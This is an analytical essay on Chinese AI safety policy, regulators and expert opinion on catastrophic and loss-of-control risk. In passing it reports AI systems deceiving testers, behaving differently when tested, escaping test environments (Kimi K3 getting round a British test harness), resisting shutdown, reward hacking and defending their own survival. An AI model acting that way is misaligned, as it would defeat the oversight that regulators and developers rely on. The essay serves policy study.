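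The absence of such a rule is more informative in China than it would be in a country without a registration system, because the CAC could add dangerous capabilities to the assessments it already demands without building a new licensing authority. One innocent explanation is that the science isn't ready. Sheehan and Singer call the measurement of AI risks immature everywhere and consider China behind the United States in testing for frontier risks, so a cautious regulator might not want to make companies pass tests that nobody trusts. But the CAC could require companies to run the tests and report the results without setting a pass mark, and it has not done that either.

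The 2023 rules also cover only services offered to the public in China. A company can train and use a powerful model internally without registering it, even though the model could seek resources or evade oversight before its release.

Recent rules on human-like AI services show that Beijing will accept commercial costs for a purpose it cares about. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation that encourages AI companions in principle but forbids them for children. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents with human-like personalities. These rules belong on the fourth level of change because they led large companies to give up products. They are evidence of what the state can do about AI when it chooses, but because they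 address emotional dependence and the protection of minors, they don't show that it is concerned about catastrophe.

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was more specific on 1 September, warning about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

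China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Companies in China must follow mandatory standards but not recommended ones, so this is the most likely route to a binding limit that addresses loss of control. The content is still uncertain. A 90-page TC260 report on agents focuses on everyday failures such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and errors that spread between systems, though it includes some measures to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene. A standard along those lines would make Chinese software more secure, but it might not require checks on whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

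A general AI law could show whether China has changed what it does, but officials are still preparing one. Sun Xiaobo, the diplomat in charge of AI at the Foreign Ministry, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on broader legislation, and the NDRC made a similar promise in November. Lawmakers had earlier been adding AI provisions to existing statutes instead of writing a single law, and a revision in late 2025 added no binding duties for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China. Experts have written their own draft laws, where they can suggest a duty to test for catastrophic risk, but such a duty binds nobody until the legislature adopts it.

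### How Chinese developers behave

Some Chinese companies have started to take precautions that no known rule requires. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) lists several from September and October 2026. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a new safety department. DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

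These steps take at least some staff time and money, and a staged release gives a company a chance to notice a problem before everyone has the model. Companies may also have ordinary commercial reasons for taking them. Customers don't want agents that fake their results, and a company whose model helped with a major cyberattack would be in serious trouble with the authorities. Officials may have encouraged some of these precautions in private, which would make them a sign of policy as well as of company caution.

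The models themselves have not clearly become safer. Concordia, which monitors the risks of frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what it considers a key threshold, though crossing it has no legal consequences. The same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

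Chinese developers also continue to publish the weights of their best models, which is perhaps the clearest conflict between their conduct and the framework. A company that releases weights can no longer withdraw the model, fix it or monitor how people use it. There are reasonable arguments for open release. Defenders can inspect the model and run it on their own machines, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July intrusion after restricted American models proved less useful. But a government that put catastrophic misuse first would presumably want some test before an irreversible release, and the Chinese state continues to support open release even though the 2026 text describes the danger.

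### Is the concern sincere?

Some American analysts believe Beijing raises AI safety mainly for diplomatic purposes. Hart, an analyst interviewed in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), says China used its talks with the Biden administration chiefly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think-tank, says China has little willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments.

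Chinese diplomats use the framework. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun mentioned the 3.0 edition in his September reply to the American extinction warnings, a day after TC260 released it. Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington later that month. TC260 has also published its editions in English, which suggests that it wants foreign readers too.

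The timing is less suspicious than it looks. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 launched the 2026 edition at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, a domestic event held every September. Sheehan and Singer point out that China could have saved the 2025 edition for the United Nations General Assembly the following week, but used that occasion to promote a vague plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. They conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. It also seems unlikely that the nine pages on managing agents were written to impress foreign diplomats.

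This reply does not resolve McGuire's doubt, which is about international commitments. Officials may worry about a danger at home and still refuse to let foreigners check what they are doing about it. The unfulfilled Seoul commitments give him some support, although companies made them, not the state.

The OhmyNews commentary offers a different explanation, in which safety is largely about domestic order. It argues that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human beings, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. Much in the 2026 framework fits this view. It lists threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and it counts foreign export controls among the risks inherent in AI, the same category as models that deceive their testers, because a country could lose its supply of chips.

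The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, makes such mixing easy. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that Chinese writers have no established definition of the term for AI. In ordinary use, it can mean that a machine no longer works according to the rules, or that people can no longer manage it.

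The regulator also has an institutional interest in the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through TC260's annual updates. The NDRC and other agencies are competing for that influence, and each update is a reminder that the CAC has the technical staff.

Still, a wish for political control or bureaucratic territory does not explain why the drafters chose these particular risks. Censors don't need a scenario in which AI gathers resources and competes with humanity, and warnings about biological weapons would be a poor cover for policing speech. Sheehan and Singer, too, see the Party's own control as part of what is at stake. The Party's wish to keep that control could be enough to produce serious rules on shutdown and oversight. It would be a less reliable motive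 for addressing dangers that fall mainly on foreigners, such as a terrorist group overseas misusing a downloaded Chinese model.

The most favourable interpretation is that Chinese concern is sincere but at an early stage. MIRI reads Chinese statements as evidence of a real wish to cooperate on the problem, although its memo contains almost nothing about domestic measures. People close to the policy offer better support. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the 2025 edition had brought existential risks, including uncontrollable AI behaviour, into policy considerations. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

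The best objection to this optimistic view is how Chinese institutions rank their priorities. The 2026 drafters call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence that commits them to preventing risks. In a report summarised by AI Safety in China, CAICT gives loss of control only "medium-low priority" because it considers the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It gives medium priority to leaks from chatbots in some industries, which are less severe but already likely. Under that method, a danger gets little attention until it becomes probable, which is a poor way to handle one that may be irreversible. CAICT does recommend long-term monitoring, and the incidents that TC260 described in 2026 might well lead it to raise its estimate of how likely loss of control is.

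These explanations partly concern different people. The researchers who test for deception and the drafters who write about self-improvement are probably worried about the things they describe. The Foreign Ministry uses their work to improve China's image, and the CAC uses it to defend its own position. It is still unclear what Xi and his colleagues believe, because they deliberate in private and have not yet had to make a visible sacrifice for safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, looking back on the period before the American company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, said that the Chinese government had put AI safety on the table but that its members "haven't made up their mind". The record since then fits that description fairly well. Officials write about loss of control in more detail every year, but the companies they regulate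 can still release a frontier model without testing for it.

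## Which Chinese experts warn of catastrophe, and which do not?

Chinese scientists wrote about AI that improves itself and escapes control several years before those ideas appeared in official guidance. The eight people in the table are among the most influential Chinese experts who have warned of catastrophe. They disagree about how close the danger is, and most of them want China to keep building advanced AI.

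| Expert | Main post | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University | Models clever enough to deceive people | Much more spending on safety research |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at Renmin University; heads a Beijing safety institute | Superintelligence whose goals differ from ours | Slower development; a world body; AI with its own morality |
| Xue Lan | Policy scholar at Tsinghua; chairs the national expert committee | Unchecked progress that ends in disaster | Human control as a norm; safety research |
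| Gao Wen | Dean at Peking University; heads a large AI laboratory | An "intelligence explosion", though he considers AGI distant | Technical countermeasures |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairs the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | AI that learns almost everything and runs far faster than people | Stronger defences |
| Zhou Bowen | Directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Abilities that outrun safety | Equal progress on both |
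| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI | Machines that people already struggle to control | Testing, supervision and legal limits |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor at Tsinghua; former president of Baidu | A technology as dangerous as nuclear power | Red lines for developers |

### How a catastrophe could happen

In 2021 Gao Wen and several colleagues published one of the first detailed Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work). According to Sheehan's summary, they argued that an AGI might be able to improve its own design repeatedly until it far surpassed human abilities. They wrote that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people had prepared enough countermeasures.

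Logogram describes a 2021 paper on the same subject by Huang Tiejun and six co-authors. It is almost certainly the same paper, since Gao and Huang both work at Peking University. Huang and his co-authors traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and a machine "consciousness" that escapes control. They proposed research on understanding and controlling AI, along with common standards for its design and training.

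Logogram finds the paper's details muddled. The paper recommends evolutionary algorithms (programs that improve by trial and selection) as a way to give an AGI human values, but in the next paragraph it calls this extremely difficult and presents emulating a whole human brain as the only way. The paper is good evidence that senior Chinese scientists took the danger seriously by 2021, but officials would have struggled to turn it into rules.

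At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. He had not necessarily changed his mind, because the 2021 argument only covers what would follow if an intelligence explosion took place. To use invented numbers, someone who sees a 1 percent chance of an explosion in the next twenty years, and a 90 percent chance that it would end in catastrophe, would put the overall risk over that period at 0.9 percent. An official could therefore accept the whole 2021 paper and still see no reason to hurry.

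Andrew Yao is more worried about models that deceive people. He began to mention safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and urgently in 2023. In June 2025, according to MIRI, he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. Deception would be especially serious for a regulator, because a model that can mislead its testers might pass the tests meant to show that it is safe.

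In October 2023 Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They warned that unchecked progress could lead to a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They outlined the research they thought necessary and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

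Xue therefore put his name to an explicit warning about extinction. That matters because he chairs the committee that called, in its 2021 ethical norms, for AI to stay under human control. But people sign joint papers because they agree with the overall message, and readers can't tell from the text how likely each author thinks extinction is. Xue studies technology policy, so he may also have relied on the computer scientists' judgment about what future systems could do.

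Zeng Yi has since repeated this warning in his own name. In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that AI might replace people and cause their extinction, because nobody had yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He argued that nobody could ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let one make their decisions. The Chinese news site Guancha used his remark about extinction as the headline of its report on the speech, *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”* (2026) ("The risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed").

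Zeng explained his reasoning further in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, which the newspaper published in January 2026 as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). English excerpts are in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to have its own consciousness and thoughts that people often cannot follow. Even a small difference between its goals and human values could then have catastrophic effects, because the system would be so capable. He doubts that today's main method of teaching models values, in which people rate the models' answers, would still work.

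His solution is for AI to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. Nobody knows how to build such a system, or how to tell real altruism from a good imitation. The idea may also conflict with his demand that people keep control of every AI system, since a machine with its own conscience might refuse its operators' orders.

Zhang Bo thinks people have already lost some control over machines. In 2022 he said that he and his colleagues had expected this only when machines approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, whose behaviour is hard to explain or predict. He also thinks intelligence and obedience inherently conflict, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act.

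At that time Zhang Bo dismissed the risk from AI weapons and was more concerned about deepfake fraud. He has since warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means that it would plan and pursue goals for itself. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

The fear of machines with their own goals extends beyond AI laboratories. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to create China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI might come to defend its "right to survive" and harm people to protect itself. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes the passage in its collection of expert statements.

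### Slowing down or building defences

Zeng is the clearest advocate of slowing down. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, and he told the People's Daily commentator that it was "better to slow down a bit" to lay a foundation for safety. Editors at a Party newspaper evidently considered superintelligence a suitable subject. Publishing an interview does not commit the Party to the interviewee's opinions, though, and China Daily printed a disclaimer above the excerpts.

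Huang Tiejun signed the same letter. In a 2025 interview he claimed that the letter had delayed GPT-5, which Logogram considers implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But in the same interview Huang rejected slowing the development of AI's abilities. He said that if a spear seems too sharp, people should build a stronger shield and leave the spear alone.

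Huang has great hopes for AGI, which he expects around 2045. In 2015 he imagined that people might merge with a "superbrain" and overcome their physical limits, and he has since called AGI a potential "guardian" of civilisation. He would therefore see giving up AGI as a huge loss, which may explain why he prefers defending against its risks to delaying it. He has asked for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but he doubts that it will happen. It has not happened at BAAI, the academy he chairs, which has produced little safety research, according to Logogram.

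Zhou Bowen proposes an "AI-45° Law". On a graph of safety against capability, progress should follow a 45-degree line, so that neither gets ahead. The rule is easy to understand but hard to apply, because safety and capability have no common unit, and a company could choose its own measures and claim to be on the line. The rule would also allow very fast development as long as safety kept up.

Zhou has at least put resources behind the idea. His laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China, in Logogram's judgment. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, he and Yao called for research to shift urgently towards safety. But his methods are less new than he suggests. He describes a move from making AI safe to making "safe AI", yet his team trained its main example, SafeWork-R1, in much the same way as other leading models.

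Zhang Ya-Qin once compared AI to nuclear technology and said that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. In 2024 he and Yao signed a statement with foreign scientists that AI could pose existential risks "within our lifetimes". The following year he and Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, wrote a People's Daily essay about promoting AI (Zhang and Huo 2025). It opens with Xi Jinping's call for self-reliance and practical applications. Zhang may well believe both that AI could destroy humanity and that China must get better at it, and his advice to officials presumably reflects both.

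### Experts with other priorities

Some Chinese scholars think talk of superintelligence is mostly salesmanship. In *超级智能是AI领域的新“话术”吗* ("Is Superintelligence Just Another Buzzword in AI"), Wu and Dong (2026) of Nanjing Normal University argue that companies and the media have hyped a vaguely defined idea to win resources and technological dominance. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises its product as almost godlike. It applies less to warnings from professors like Zeng, who has no such product to sell, and it doesn't show whether the technology is dangerous.

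Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, replied in the same journal. Yang (2026), in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), accepts that the hype can do harm but says that dwelling on it leads the debate astray. He takes superintelligence seriously for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. He is interested in whether such a machine could solve philosophical problems that lie beyond human experience.

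Other doubts concern the technology. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), a column by Yang Yanqing and An Xu, says that many obstacles remain between AGI and superintelligence. Zhang Bo, despite his warnings, also doubts current methods. He thinks that AI built only on data will remain fragile and hard to explain, so on his account bigger versions of today's language models would not be enough. He thinks scientists need to combine learning from data with the older approach of programming in human knowledge.

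Many advisers and officials put other dangers first. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, is fairly optimistic about China's AI industry but gloomier about AI's effects on society and the economy, according to the English introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy*. In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI's dangers that did not mention extinction. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen put social instability from deepfakes and influence campaigns first and cyber threats second.

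Chen's ranking is not surprising, since his ministry deals with those threats and they are already happening, whereas the extinction scenario depends on machines that nobody has built yet. Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Someone with that view can take loss of control seriously and still regard it as another problem for regulators to manage.

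The founders of China's leading AI companies are open about wanting to build AGI. Several of them spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates much of what they said. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, quoted a conversation with his company's model, Kimi, in arguing that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

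Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (now Z.ai), wants models to understand and explain their own behaviour. He considers machine self-awareness possible and worth exploring, and has said that AI might one day be conscious. Zeng and Zhang Bo see a conscious machine as central to the danger. They and Tang may disagree partly because they use the words differently. A model that can explain its actions might be easier to supervise, while one with its own long-term goals would be harder, and nobody has shown how to produce the first kind of self-awareness without the second.

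The speakers in Beijing also worried about falling behind. Tang said the gap with the United States might still be widening despite the success of Chinese open models. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He said that serving customers used up most of what his own side had. A laboratory in that position would find it hard to spend a third of its research budget on safety.

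*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies are convinced AGI is coming but haven't thought as seriously about superintelligence. This could explain how a founder can be both ambitious and calm. AI that merely matches people might cause unemployment or help criminals, but most arguments about extinction involve a system that people can no longer outwit. Not everyone at these companies is calm, though. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a 2024 statement by Chinese and foreign scientists on red lines that AI developers should not cross.

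### Professors, executives and training abroad

Academics usually have more influence on Chinese AI policy than executives do, partly because they tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Executives also have a lot to lose by speaking out. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A professor can more easily present advice as a service to the state, without being suspected of protecting a product.

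This probably helps the people who warn of catastrophe, because many of them are professors. But professors have often been executives too. Tang has taught at Tsinghua for about twenty years and built his company from research there, and Zhang Ya-Qin ran Baidu before he joined the university. Officials who consult Tsinghua about AI might hear from Yao about deception or from Tang about the need to catch up.

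Several of the worried scientists spent time in the United States. Yao worked at top American universities for thirty years before returning to China in 2004, Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM, and Zhang Bo spent two years at the University of Illinois. The dates don't fit well with the idea that they brought their fears home with them. Yao had been back for some sixteen years when he began to speak about AI safety, and Zhang Bo's stay was around 1980, long before the debate over large language models.

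Foreign training also doesn't predict which experts worry about catastrophe. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at Tencent, used to work at OpenAI, but at the Beijing summit he talked about the shortage of chipmaking machines and of people willing to take risks.

What these scientists read and whom they talk to now are more likely influences. Zhou presented his 45-degree line soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph, and Logogram suspects a connection. Sheehan notes that Chinese technical papers on safety often build on work from Western universities. Years abroad make it easier to follow that work and to know the researchers who do it, which may be why Yao could join Hinton and Bengio as a co-author.

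### How many experts are worried?

Most English-language evidence about Chinese experts comes from people who were looking for statements of concern. Wasil and Durgin searched first for the Chinese term for AGI, then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and kept statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They say they did not try to describe the debate about how plausible those risks are. MIRI's memo, which has "Promising Signals" in its title, quotes no sceptics. Logogram chose three scientists partly because they were among the most vocal on safety.

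Such collections can show that some prominent people hold a view, but not how common it is. A list of quotations from ten worried professors looks the same whether they have twenty colleagues or two thousand. Professors who think the subject is silly may never mention it, and translators have little reason to look for them.

The collections also overlap. Sheehan quotes the line about an "inevitably" catastrophic result, and so do Wasil and Durgin, who credit it to Peking University scientists without naming Gao, so a reader could count one paper twice. Zeng's remark that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants appears in Wasil and Durgin and again in MIRI. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk as an "influential minority".

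Yao, Xue and Zeng are in the minority, but they all help lead CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, and their access to policymakers probably affects policy more than the average computer scientist's opinion does. Whether Chinese experts in general would support limits that require sacrifices, however, also depends on what the others think.

Surveys avoid the selection problem, at least in part, because researchers also record the answers of people who aren't worried. In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students, 510 from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University. They recruited them through online forums open only to current students and paid them a few yuan each. The results suggest that Yao and Zeng were far from typical even at China's best universities:

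| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7.5% no |
| Could AI threaten humanity with extinction? | 17% yes, 64% no |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no |
| Should the world pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no |
| Should the Chinese government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no |
| Will AI be developed safely without US-China cooperation? | 26% yes, 61% no |

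The students ranked AI that pursues the wrong goals last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This view is not unique to China, since Americans ranked AI similarly in a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities. The two groups differed more on pausing AI development, which about half or more of American adults supported in 2023. These comparisons are rough because the American polls covered all adults, not just students, and were taken about a year earlier.

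Twice as many students supported a pause as feared extinction, so many supporters must have had other reasons. The students' top concern about AI was surveillance and loss of privacy. A government might be able to win public support for limits on AI without convincing people that AI could kill everyone.

The survey has serious weaknesses. The students chose to take part, and they do not represent Chinese people in general, let alone scientists or officials. They gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made some cautious. Such caution would matter most for the questions on regulation and cooperation with America, where the popular answer was also the government's position.

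In 2023, Zeng's own research centre published a survey of people closer to the field, students and scholars in AI-related subjects. Of these respondents, 76 percent thought "strong AI" (a loose term for anything from human-level AI to superintelligence) was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050, according to the survey, which Corvino and Li cite. Respondents with that timetable had little reason to treat the danger as urgent. Both surveys predate the 2026 reports of models resisting shutdown and attacking real systems, so they are a less reliable guide to what experts and students believe now.

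## How does an expert's warning reach the leadership?

Most expert advice on AI in China goes to ministries and regulators, and only some of it goes higher. Officials consult professors when they draft a rule, and ministries compete to put their own issues in front of the Party's top bodies. Outsiders can follow the advice fairly well at the ministry level, because experts talk about their work and regulators publish drafts, but they can't follow it once it reaches the leaders' offices.

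### Expert committees and ministry think-tanks

Some ministries have standing committees of outside experts. The most important one for this subject is the AI governance committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Xue Lan chairs it, and Zeng Yi is a member. The committee can publish principles, but these are soft law, so nobody faces a penalty for ignoring them.

Advisers on such committees don't necessarily want tighter control of powerful models. Pan Helin, an economist on a committee of the industry ministry (MIIT), says in National Business Daily's *再提“人工智能+”！* (2026) ("'AI+' comes up again") that China should put practical uses first instead of competing over model size. He also wants mandatory safety tests before launch in medicine, finance, energy and government services, with lighter rules for office software and entertainment. Under such rules, a very capable model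 could face little testing if its maker sold it for office work.

The internet regulator, the CAC, consults much more widely when it writes a rule. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), more than a hundred experts may contribute to a single regulation. Some only comment, while others draft passages themselves, sometimes in a formal "expert drafting small group". The CAC needs the help because it knows more about controlling online content than about AI. Sheehan's 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, reports that when CAC officials first met companies about their algorithms, they showed so little grasp of the technical details that the companies' representatives had to use metaphors to explain them.

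The CAC has a dozen or more bureaus, and the head of each may have his own network of experts, so the experts it consults depend partly on which bureau drafts the rule. The draft then goes to the other bureaus, other ministries, the public, and back to the ministries. An expert's proposal can be cut at any of these stages.

Think-tanks attached to ministries do more of the technical work. The best known is CAICT, which belongs to MIIT but has also worked closely with the CAC. In practice it leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the group behind the companies' safety commitments of December 2024. Through the alliance, officials can try out pledges, tests and certificates on companies before turning any into rules.

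### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo had held two study sessions on AI as of July 2026, according to United Daily News' *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026) ("AI has twice been on the Politburo's study agenda"). Gao Wen lectured at the first in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning at the second on 25 April 2025. CSET has translated the summary of the second session. Sheehan wrote in August 2024, before Zheng's lecture, that Gao was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

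An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk gives good reasons to doubt that a lecture to the Politburo is a good chance to change the leaders' minds. Party staff choose the lecturer and work with him to fit the text to the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. A professor who spoke about historical materialism in 2013 said he needed over three months to prepare. The session usually spreads a view that Xi already holds. If experts persuade anyone, they probably do it earlier, while the staff are gathering material, but that is a guess.

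The official summaries don't reveal how the members reacted. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* ("Study sessions of the 20th Politburo") lists the sessions up to October 2024 and uses almost the same sentence for every lecture, in which the speaker explains the subject and makes suggestions, and the members listen carefully and discuss it. So the report that they "listened attentively" to Zheng means very little. Of the twelve lecturers on the list, seven came from the Party, the armed forces or state research institutes, and five from universities.

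The writer in ChinaTalk is encouraged that both Gao and Zheng have spoken about the dangers of AI. But Gao's paper on AGI came out three years after his lecture, which weakens the point. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword, which is a fairly mild warning. Xue Lan has lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019, on emergency management, so the leaders know him at least partly as an expert on how governments handle disasters.

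The State Council holds study sessions too. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lectured at one in February 2026, according to etnet's *李強：全面推進人工智能科技創新、產業發展和賦能應用* (2026) ("Li Qiang: Advance AI innovation, industry and applications across the board"). The subject was the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. Premier Li Qiang's published remarks from the session are mostly about algorithms, computing power and commercial uses, with one passage on laws and ethics. Zhou wants safety to advance as fast as capability, but it isn't public whether he told Li this.

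Study sessions may matter more for what officials do afterwards. MIIT, for instance, quoted a 2019 session in its 2021 guidance on blockchain. In April 2025 Xi asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. National Business Daily reports that the Central Committee and the State Council repeated these words in a joint policy document on 9 October 2026. The words come at the end of a passage on spreading AI through industry and are no more specific than in 2025. Still, an official who wants money for an AI warning system can now cite the Party's highest bodies.

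### Internal reports and draft laws

Chinese journalists, think-tanks and universities also write confidential reports for officials, known as neican (内参, "internal reference"). A leader who finds one useful may write a comment on it, which lower officials often treat as an instruction. These reports may be the best route for a blunt warning, because the author doesn't have to worry about how the public will react. They are also the hardest route to study because they are secret, so any claim that a particular warning about loss of control reached Xi this way is a guess.

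Scholars' draft laws, by contrast, are public. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing an AI law. That August, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law, and in March 2024 a group that included Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, published another. These drafts show what the scholars want, but not whether officials agree. Sheehan's 2023 paper suggested that an official draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, but in November 2026 officials were still promising to speed up the work. Until they publish a draft, nobody can check which of the scholars' ideas they adopted.

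### Sheehan's account of how rules are made

In his papers of 2023 and 2024, Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as a funnel with four layers. A change in the real world creates a problem, and economic conditions limit what officials can do about it. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand the problem. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue over solutions in what he calls the "world of ideas". Finally, the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. The order isn't fixed, and a proposal can move back and forth between layers.

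The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms show how this works. By 2016 Toutiao, an app whose algorithm picked stories to suit each reader, was China's most popular news app. Its founder said it didn't need an editor-in-chief. The Party expects to decide which news people see, so it treated the app as a threat, and the People's Daily attacked it in a series of articles. The CAC eventually wrote rules to control such algorithms. The market regulator co-signed the rules late in the process, and the final text included a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, probably at its request.

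These rules include a surprising protection for food-delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu reported that delivery algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The CAC's August 2021 draft required companies to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this requirement.

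This is the best evidence in either paper that outsiders can get a provision into a rule even when the regulator had no obvious reason to want that provision. But they did it by making the public angry about deaths that had already happened, and people who warn about loss of control have no such victims. The authorities were also selective about whom they listened to. Police arrested a prominent labour organiser for delivery workers in early 2021, a few months before the government adopted some of the protections that workers needed.

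Sheehan works backwards from finished rules to find where each idea came from. This method can show how an idea got into the rules, but it leaves out the ideas that officials rejected, so it probably makes the system look more open to experts than it is.

Xi plays a small part in this account. Sheehan noted in a 2023 paper that state media had not described Xi as directing the AI rules, though they often describe him that way in other fields. The rules also lacked the uncompromising style of policies he controlled closely, such as the COVID lockdowns. On this view, he sets a general direction, and nobody proposes anything that contradicts his stated wishes. Experts could therefore get protections for delivery workers without convincing Xi. A rule that slowed China's best laboratories would be different, because it would conflict with his calls for self-reliance and rapid progress in AI.

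### "Always under human control"

MOST's expert committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. One of the six basic norms, on keeping AI controllable, gives people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system from running, and requires that AI be "always under human control". Sheehan sees this as the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered policy. The rights listed in the norm also suggest a more ordinary concern, such as letting a customer leave a conversation with a chatbot. The committee did not describe a catastrophe, though the ability to stop a system would matter in one.

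The same Chinese phrase (始终处于人类控制之下) appears in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and in the Chinese text of his 2026 Shanghai speech. Because the wording is identical, the Initiative's drafters probably took it from the *Norms* or from another official text that had borrowed it. It isn't known who suggested it. MOST is a plausible source, since one of its vice-ministers represented China at the Bletchley summit a few weeks later, but the Foreign Ministry, which handles AI diplomacy, may have found the phrase itself.

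If the committee's arguments had persuaded the leaders, some of its reasoning should appear in the Initiative alongside the phrase. Very little does, since human control is only one item on a list of duties for developers. The phrase was also easy for Xi to accept because it committed him to nothing he didn't already want. He had been asking for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since 2018, mainly with national control in mind. Most likely, officials found the phrase useful and nobody had to change Xi's mind.

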